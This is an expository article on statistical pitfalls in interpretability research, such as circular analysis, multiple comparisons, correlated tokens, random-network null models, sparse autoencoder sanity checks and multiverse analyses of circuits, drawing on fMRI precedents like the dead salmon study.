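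*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports practically no bias (+0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another) in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. But the test compares a fixed setting of 8 dimensions with a procedure that chooses among ten settings, so it provides little evidence about the bias from choosing the best layer. The uncertainty in each score (about 0.04 to 0.05) is also larger than either difference. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), earlier work found that this kind of inflation grows with the number of settings tried and is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, which fits the table above.

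### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists publicly argued about this problem more than a decade before it came up in language models. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain, called *voxels*. Researchers usually look for the voxels that respond to something and then analyse them in detail. If they use the same data for both steps, the analysis is *circular*. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis.

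Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how bad the distortion can get. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the voxels that differed between conditions, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half and trained a classifier. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

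Selecting voxels without using the test half reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the kind of judgement also dropped to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The circular analysis had made the two findings look equally good, but only the one about the kind of object was real.

Researchers can easily make the same mistake with features. Suppose a researcher has 200 statements and 32,768 features, picks the 50 features that best separate true statements from false ones, and only then splits the statements into training and test halves to evaluate a probe on those 50 features. Even if every feature is pure noise, the probe will typically score above 90% on the test half, because the test statements helped to choose the features.

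Researchers know not to score a probe on the examples that trained it. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, enough for a linear probe to classify 768 training examples perfectly under almost any labelling. Choosing a layer or a set of features is also a kind of fitting, though a less obvious one, and some recent work handles it properly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chooses among 32 layers using only training data, so the choice cannot inflate the results on the evaluation sets.

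Correcting for multiple tests does not remove the bias from using the same data to select a region and then test it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a correction that kept the family-wise error rate at 5%. When they then compared A with B in that region, using the same data, the difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero. The search had found the right region, but it tended to include voxels where noise had raised the response to A.

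Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned the correlations above 0.8 that many studies had reported between brain activity and personality. Both fMRI and personality questionnaires give varying results when repeated, and this noise weakens any measured correlation. Given the usual reliability of these measures, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of about 0.74 at most. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. More than half had selected voxels that correlated with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

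Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and kept the voxels whose correlations passed a threshold of p < 0.01. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so the reported correlation was bound to be high. The √(2 ln m / n) rule gives 1.36 here, which is impossible for a correlation, so the sample is far too small for the search. They also compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over 10 days, and found a set of stocks that had a correlation of −0.87 with it by chance.

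Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, replied that Vul and colleagues had overstated their case and cast unfair suspicion on the field's standard tests, which already account for the number of voxels. They have a point about whether the effects exist, since Vul and colleagues accept that a properly corrected threshold should show that a correlation is not zero, while doubting that every study applied the correction properly. But such a threshold does not establish the size of the effect, and most readers of a paper that reports a correlation of 0.88 will take that number as an estimate of the size.

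### Naming a feature after seeing what activates it

SAE researchers face a version of this problem that doesn't involve p-values. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what those texts have in common. Because almost any set of texts has something in common, the name may reflect a coincidence.

Suppose 50 of 100 texts are about medicine, and each of 32,768 features activates on 10 of the texts at random. The chance that a given feature activates only on medical texts is about 0.0006, so about 19 features will look like perfect medicine detectors. A researcher who would accept any of 20 topics, each covering half the texts, will find nearly 400 apparent detectors.

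Gelman and Loken describe the same trap in psychology. A researcher who runs only one test may still have a multiplicity problem, because different data would have led to a different test that seemed just as reasonable. They point out that one scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to many statistical ones, and that good scientists are skilled at finding a plausible story for whichever comes out significant. In interpretability, the search space includes all the names a researcher would have accepted for a feature, though nobody can count them.

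The same difficulty arises when a language model describes the features. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the contexts that activate a feature most strongly and returns both a description and a score for how interpretable the feature is. The score therefore measures how well the description fits the contexts it was based on. *ScopeSAE* scores 100 features drawn at random from those that pass a basic filter, which prevents anyone from choosing the most appealing ones. It also checks GPT-4o's judgements against those of human annotators, but neither step tests the descriptions on new text.

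Large dictionaries also contain several features that fit the same label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists five features in one layer of a single SAE that all broadly refer to coffee. A researcher who reports "the coffee feature" may have had five chances to find one that gives a good result.

When researchers run a sparse autoencoder over millions of tokens, a consistent pattern in a feature's top examples is unlikely to be pure chance. A more likely mistake is giving the feature a name that is too broad or too narrow. If the top examples are all about coffee, the feature may also activate on tea, or only on coffee in recipes, and researchers can't tell which from the examples that suggested the name.

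### Correlated layers

Neighbouring layers tend to produce false positives together, so a sweep over layers amounts to fewer independent tests than the number of layers. If the scores of 12 useless probes have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the best score averages 52.6% on 200 examples, compared with 55.8% if the scores were independent. The best of two or three independent probes would average about 52.6% too.

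Correlation between features usually helps less. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 noise variables, half of which had correlations of 0.8 with each other, and found that the largest chance correlation did not change much. This is again because of the logarithm in the rule. If the 32,768 features amounted to only a tenth as many independent ones, the rule would give 0.40 with 100 examples, compared with 0.46 if they were all independent.

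Correlated layers also make a finding hard to locate. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model writes a program, whether the program will work. The study chooses the best layer separately for each of 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was best in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, and the layers next to layer 30 are statistically indistinguishable from it. These results support a claim about a range of late layers, but not about layer 30 in particular.

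A smooth curve of accuracy across layers is not much reassurance, because if the layers share their noise as well as their signal, a lucky sample will produce a smooth curve too. People still tend to trust a peak more when the layers around it also score well. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) argues that layer selection can inflate scores only slightly because the three best layers of each model have nearly equal scores. That limits the gain from picking one of the three over another, but it doesn't protect against an error that raises all three together. When the study repeated its measurements on a separate test split, 9 of 12 models scored lower than before, one of them by 14%.

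### Correlated tokens

A search is more likely to produce a chance finding than it looks when its examples are correlated, although correlation among layers has the opposite effect. The n in every formula above is the number of *independent* examples. A researcher who records activations at every token of every answer can easily have 10,000 data points from only 50 answers.

Biologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of testing whether two rats, each measured ten times, come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives 0.287, because there are only two independent observations. In a comparison of two groups with ten observations each, even a correlation of 0.3 within the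 groups raises the false positive rate from 5% to 37%.

Tokens from the same answer can be very similar. In one demonstration, a small reasoning model answered 50 exam questions, and a researcher recorded one layer's activations at more than 10,000 tokens. The researcher then used a simple linear classifier to predict which of the 50 answers a single token came from. It was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A different kind of classifier was right 65% of the time.

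Cross-validation can seriously overstate how well a probe detects correctness if the data are split by token. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents that it is about to get a question wrong. They label every token according to whether its answer turned out to be correct, divide the tokens into five parts, train a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate. Each answer then has tokens in both the training and the test parts, so the probe can do well by recognising the answer and reproducing its label, without picking up anything about correctness. If it recognised the answer for 90% of the tokens and guessed on the rest, it would score 95%, even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

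Keeping all the tokens of an answer in the same part of the data solves this, because the probe is then tested only on answers it has never seen. Acharya and colleagues did the same with words, so that no word appeared in both the training and the test data. Grouping removes the false generalisation, but it does not create more independent examples.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of observations, k is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. For 50 answers of 200 tokens each, with a correlation of 0.3 between the probe's errors within an answer, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 165 independent ones. The standard error of a useless probe's accuracy is then 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the tokens are treated as independent. A chance deviation of one true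 standard error will therefore look like a result nearly eight standard errors from chance.

If the label applies to the whole answer and the feature hardly varies within it, the effective sample size can fall to 50. The largest chance correlation in a search through 32,768 features is then about 0.6. Treating all 10,000 tokens as independent would give an estimate below 0.05.

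## What do the same analyses find where there is nothing to find?

The formulas for chance findings depend on the effective number of independent tests and examples, which researchers can rarely work out exactly. They can measure chance findings more directly by running the whole analysis on something that lacks the structure they are looking for. Neuroscientists did this with a dead fish, and interpretability researchers do it with untrained networks.

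### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 responded to the photographs at p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about 8 on average, often clustered together. When they controlled either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

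In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues checked how many fMRI papers from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. The share ranged from 60% to 75% across five journals, but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session had corrected. People often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present brain images, calls this a misreading, because the salmon study's point was only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. A scan of a second salmon, shown a flashing checkerboard, also produced clusters before correction and none after.

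### A random network and film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early transformer. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens in each sentence and extracted the *principal components*, the directions along which these averages vary most. They correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative, and some of the correlations passed p < 0.05.

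With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is significant at the 0.05 level. Someone who tested 50 components at each of 12 layers would find about 30 such correlations by chance. A Bonferroni correction for those 600 tests would raise the threshold to about 0.23. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, to imitate the salmon study, and they do not expect these weak correlations to survive one. The main problem here is the number of tests, and the standard correction fixes it.

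The same random network also produced a result that a correction for multiple testing would not remove. A simple probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance, even though the network had never learned anything about language.

The probe succeeds because the words carry the sentiment. A random BERT assigns each token a random vector and uses the same one every time that token appears. Two random vectors in BERT's 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the average over a sentence approximately records which words it contains. A linear probe can then find a direction that separates the vectors for words like "wonderful" from those for words like "terrible". Random layers make this record noisier, but the residual stream still contains it.

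The activations of a random network contain information about sentiment, and the probe correctly detects it. But it would be wrong to claim that the network computed the sentiment. The researchers treat this mismatch between the measurement and the claim as a separate kind of failure from not correcting for multiple testing.

### A test against random networks

Comparing a probe with random guessing shows only whether the activations contain the information. To find out whether training made a difference, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network with randomised copies of it. The researcher chooses a score, such as probe accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. They then repeat the identical analysis on B randomised copies and calculate

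p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.040. The added 1s count the trained network as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network's result would be equally likely to have any rank among the 101 results, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

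That guarantee holds for any number of copies, but with B copies p cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100, and both are too large to pass a strict correction over many layers.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

Sentiment probes using 1,000 film-review sentences beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of a trained BERT. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks at the usual 0.05 level. At each layer, at least 5 of the random networks did as well as the trained one.

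A correction for multiple testing could not have revealed this, because the mistake was using guessing as the baseline. If a probe classifies 700 of 1,000 sentences correctly, the p-value against guessing is about 10⁻³⁷, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for any number of probes anyone could run.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made that advantage significant. The task also gives a trained network little chance to outperform a random one, because individual words often reveal whether a review is positive. Phrases such as "not a bad film", in which individual words suggest the wrong sentiment, would be a better test.

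**Parts of speech.** The second set of probes labelled each token as a noun, verb and so on, using 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. Their lead over the random networks was much smaller than their lead over a baseline that always picks the most common label. Again, the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe that can identify the word can label it correctly. Context only matters for words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

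False positives can occur in several neighbouring layers at once, so the p-values alone do not rule out multiple testing as an explanation for the results in the middle layers. But earlier research had also found that accuracy peaks in those layers, which makes a chance result much less likely.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probes could predict.

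R² was already about 0.45 in the embeddings, which makes sense because pieces of names such as "San" or "shire" narrow down where a place is likely to be. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their R² was about 25 standard deviations higher.

A gap of 25 standard deviations is far too large to come from searching over a dozen layers, so the layers do add some geographical information. But the gap measures the reliability of the improvement rather than its size, which is modest. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was mostly present before they ran.

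### What each null model tests

A *null model* is a version of the network, data or labels that lacks the claimed structure. Different null models remove different kinds of structure, so a finding can pass a test against one and fail against another.

| Null model | What it destroys | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | Whether the pattern could arise by chance |
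| Random weights throughout | Everything learned in training | Whether training matters |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the layers learned | Whether the layers add anything to the embeddings |
| One random block of layers | What that block learned | Whether the finding depends on that block |
| Randomly rotated activations | Alignment with particular neurons or features | Whether individual units matter |
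| Partly trained network | What the network learned later | When the structure appeared |
| A new random vector each time a token appears | The identity of the words | Whether the finding depends on recognising words |

Shuffling the labels is the right comparison for the problem in the salmon study. If researchers repeat their whole search on shuffled labels, they can see how good the best result looks when there is no relationship to find. But a sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights would pass this test easily, because the words themselves predict the sentiment. Comparing a trained network with a randomised one shows whether a probe's result depends on training, since randomising the weights removes only what the network learned and leaves the words intact.

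Some comparisons are useless for some methods. For example, rotating all the activations preserves the distances and angles between them, so an ordinary linear probe will score the same before and after. This comparison is helpful only when the claim is about particular neurons or features.

These checks rarely take enough compute to justify skipping them. A researcher can shuffle the labels, rotate the activations or randomise one block without training a new network, and each draw needs at most one extra run over the data.

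### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The problem is harder for SAEs, because they are supposed to discover units of meaning without labels. Researchers often judge them by how well a language model can describe what each feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything.

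One study trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. The first version used the weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The control was the trained model with each token given a new random vector every time it appeared.

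The test used 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A language model read texts that activated a feature, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one.

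Multiple testing did not cause this result. Heap and colleagues sampled the features at random and reported overall scores rather than picking the best-looking features, so correcting for the number of features would have made no difference. The pattern was also similar when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

The control suggests that this happens because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can easily learn a feature that responds to a single token, which is trivial to describe. In one fully randomised model, a feature in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so even an abstract description doesn't prove that the feature is abstract.

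Heap and colleagues found that another measure, the *entropy* of the tokens that activated each feature, did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. Entropy is low if a feature responds to only one or two tokens and high if it responds to many. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised models. Some features of the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as one would expect of features that represent concepts.

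There is also a mathematical reason why random layers can preserve the structure that SAEs look for. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the few concepts that are present and each column of D is the direction for one concept. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z stays the same, so the output is still a sum of a few directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In simulations, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could make their input look sparser, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the sparse structure of language or create some of their own.

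Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that how consistently SAE features reappear across training runs also separates trained networks from random ones. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and fewer than a tenth in 5% or less. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still got high scores for their descriptions.

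Simple single-token features were unstable, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features, so each run may have covered a different selection of tokens. Stability measures something that the description scores miss, but it does not show that the network uses a feature. An unstable feature is also not necessarily noise. In the trained network, the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same *subspace* (a smaller set of dimensions within the activations), as if each run had divided up the same region differently.

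### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their null models therefore test what the SAE learned, while Heap and colleagues' null models test what the network learned.

An SAE has an *encoder*, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds each feature's direction. The researchers trained one set of SAEs with a fixed random decoder and another with a fixed random encoder. In a third set, the decoder could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

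They report that these baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), *sparse probing* (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while keeping French as the city's language.

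However, these numbers come from different baselines. The averages for one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B show that no single baseline does this well on everything.

| SAE | Variance reproduced | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

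The editing scores also need a different baseline. They average success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In one test on Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The random decoder's 0.554 on Gemma is therefore little better than no edit, while 0.728 is a real success.

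That success came from the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting point, but a decoder can learn a lot while staying that near. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that vector, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these decoder directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but they can get much closer to it than a random direction would.

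With a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, causal editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. This is better evidence that an SAE can do well on these measures without finding the right directions, although its encoder was still free to learn.

The learned encoder matters for sparse probing in particular, because the probe uses only the feature activations, not the decoder. An SAE with a random decoder can still learn useful features of a trained network. Its score of 0.692 shows that sparse probing is a poor test of the decoder's directions, but it doesn't show that random features are almost as good as learned ones.

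"Nearly match" also understates a fairly consistent advantage for full training. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. If there were no real differences, about 1.5 false positives would be expected for each measure. The fully trained SAEs were better at reproducing the activations in all 30. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the probing and editing comparisons that were not significant.

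Even so, the experiments show that the interpretability score stays high when the decoder is nearly random, so a high score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own units. Reproducing the activations is not sufficient evidence either. In a simulation with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. These failures are large and systematic, and correcting for multiple tests would not fix them.

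Multiplicity does affect sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance. The SAE with the random encoder shows this most clearly, because training could not steer its features towards anything. It still scored 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The √(2 ln m / n) rule, with n now the number of dimensions instead of examples, roughly estimates how much similarity can arise by chance. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to any given concept's direction will have a similarity of about 0.10, compared with the typical 0.02. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so closer matches are likely.

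A random direction that happens to point slightly towards French text will respond to French in every new sample, so it will pass a holdout test. With enough examples, it will also pass a correction for testing all 73,728 features. To measure how much of a feature's score comes from the size of the search, researchers have to search an equally large dictionary of random directions and compare the best results from the two dictionaries.

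## How much does a circuit depend on the choices of the analyst?

Besides using a null model, which applies the same analysis to a changed network, researchers can vary the analysis of the same network. Finding a circuit requires choosing a dataset, an ablation method, a metric and a threshold, and each usually has several reasonable options. If the result changes with these choices, the published circuit is one of many that researchers could have reported.

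### One analysis that stands for many

A p-value assumes that the choice of test did not depend on the data. Researchers accused of multiple testing often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test, but that is not enough if different data would have led them to a different test. Gelman and Loken think that researchers in psychology often choose their tests after seeing the data, and that the word "fishing" misleads people who know that they never tried test after test.

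In their example, researchers believe that Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, and so would an effect found only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. If the researchers look at both groups and test only the more promising one at the 0.05 level, their false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if they had run both tests and reported the better one.

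A researcher studying a circuit can easily choose a metric after seeing which one gives the clearer result. Suppose that patching a head has an unclear effect on the probability of the right answer but a clear effect on the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers. The researcher may report only the logit difference because they think it is less noisy, which may be true. But if the probability had given the clearer result, they could have defended reporting only that just as well. Switching between the two metrics can change which components rank as most important, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026).

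### One neuron, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that what a neuron appears to represent can depend on the choice of dataset. The paper examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT (a neuron here is one of the numbers in the activation). The top sentences for neuron 221 were about song titles in one dataset and historical events with dates in another. The neurons examined showed an average of about 2.5 different patterns across datasets, and random directions in the activations also showed patterns that changed with the dataset.

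They trace the problem partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English sentences. If a neuron responds to something complicated, the trivia questions that activate it most will have something in common that the most activating sentences from novels lack. The geometry of BERT's activations also contributes, because sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

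A researcher has to try a different dataset to expose this mistake, because neuron 221 would keep responding to song titles in every new sample from the first one. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may escape the illusion because it studies neurons that predict one particular next token, and because it uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Its examples for each neuron come from at least two of these. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that kept the same meaning across datasets.

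### Running every defensible analysis

Published circuit studies can also contradict each other. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about how small networks compute group operations, such as combining two permutations. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly.

Psychologists can test how much such choices matter with a *multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. The researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports how the results vary. Each combination is called a *specification*. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that no multiverse is the "correct" one, and that including many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

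Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this method to circuits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and a circuit could be a source for that documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same network with the same software would write the same documentation.

The network was GPT-2 small, and the task was the Mary-and-John task described earlier, known as *indirect object identification*. Mahale took every option from a published implementation. There were seven ways of scoring edges and seven ablation methods. Five of the ablation methods could use any of four kinds of corrupted prompt, and the other two did not use corrupted prompts, which makes 22 combinations. Two prompt templates, five random samples of prompts, four metrics and three thresholds bring the total to

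7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications.

One of the scoring methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Before running the analysis, Mahale registered the plan and wrote an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

In 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program generated a standard statement of which layers the circuit mainly used and how widely it was spread across the network's components. The table shows how often each statement occurred.

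| Layers named | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

Two specifications drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. This *flip rate* is about 1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + …), where each squared term is the chance that both specifications give a particular statement. With nine possible statements, it cannot go much above 89%. Of the two most common statements, one attributes the network's behaviour to the early layers and the other attributes the same behaviour to the late layers.

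The circuits also overlapped little. Researchers usually measure overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. The median pair had a Jaccard index of 4%.

Agreeing on one choice would not solve the problem. If all analysts used the same metric, the flip rate would fall to 59%. Agreeing on any other single choice would leave it at 70% or more.

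### The effect of circuit size

These figures reflect differences in the size of the circuits as well as in which edges they include. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of all the edges in GPT-2 small. By this measure, the overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.1%, even if the larger one contains the smaller. If every smaller circuit had been inside every larger one, the median overlap would still have been only 5%. The median of 4% is therefore very weak evidence that the methods found different edges. Better evidence is that only 1% of all pairs had an overlap above 80%, although about a fifth of the pairs were equal in size.

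Because circuit size distorts the pooled results, Mahale also reports the flip rate among circuits of the same size. It is 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the methods do better than random selection. Both figures are averages, and the rates vary widely with size, as a selection of the sizes shows.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
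|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always led to the same statement, which lowers the average flip rate at fixed size. Without them, the rate is about 45%. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges also all lead to the same statement, because they include every head and MLP in the network. A statement about such a large circuit is therefore little evidence of what the method found.

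The counts also help to explain the contradiction between early and late layers. The 2,692 largest circuits almost certainly all belong in the "early, distributed" cell, since no other cell for distributed circuits contains that many. Among the remaining circuits, about two-thirds point to the late layers and a fifth to the early ones. An analyst who did not count a third of the network as a circuit would therefore see much more agreement than the headline figure suggests, though still too little to name the late layers confidently in a legal document.

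Fixing both the ablation method and the corrupted prompt may also reduce the disagreement. The combination of these two choices accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size, and holding size constant lowers the flip rate far more than fixing any single choice.

The threshold also complicates the results because it rejected specifications unevenly across the four metrics. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, and *sufficiency* measures how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves alone. The threshold rejected 0.3% of specifications that used comprehensiveness and 78% of those that used sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%.

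A multiverse also gives every specification equal weight, whereas real researchers mostly use a few popular settings, so the 73% is not the chance that two research teams would disagree. It comes from one small model and one task, and Mahale has registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m. The study does establish that an analyst who wanted to attribute the behavior to either the early or the late layers could have found published settings to support that conclusion.

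### Changing the data

Even with the settings fixed, a circuit depends on which prompts the researcher used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time. An edge's effect typically varied from input to input by about half its average size. Exact measurement requires running the network again for every edge, so most researchers use a faster approximation called *edge attribution patching*, which estimates the effects from gradients. These estimates often varied by more than their average size.

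Averaging over many inputs removes most of this noise. If the standard deviation across inputs equals the mean, an average over 100 independent inputs will typically be within about 10% of the true value. But circuit discovery then applies a cut-off, and a small error can add or remove edges whose scores are close to it.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much this matters using the *bootstrap*. They created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They then repeated the whole search on each new dataset. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

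Newly generated examples gave an average overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. It seems odd that new data changed the circuit less than resampling the old data did. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original examples, which adds noise. The averages also cover slightly different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

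They then held the data fixed and tried seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One task was to continue a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. Six of the seven circuits for this task were about equally good, giving a different output from the full model on 19–20% of examples. Yet one of them had 10 edges, only three of which also appeared in the 28-edge circuit used for comparison. That circuits with such different edges performed about equally well suggests that there may be several good circuits rather than one.

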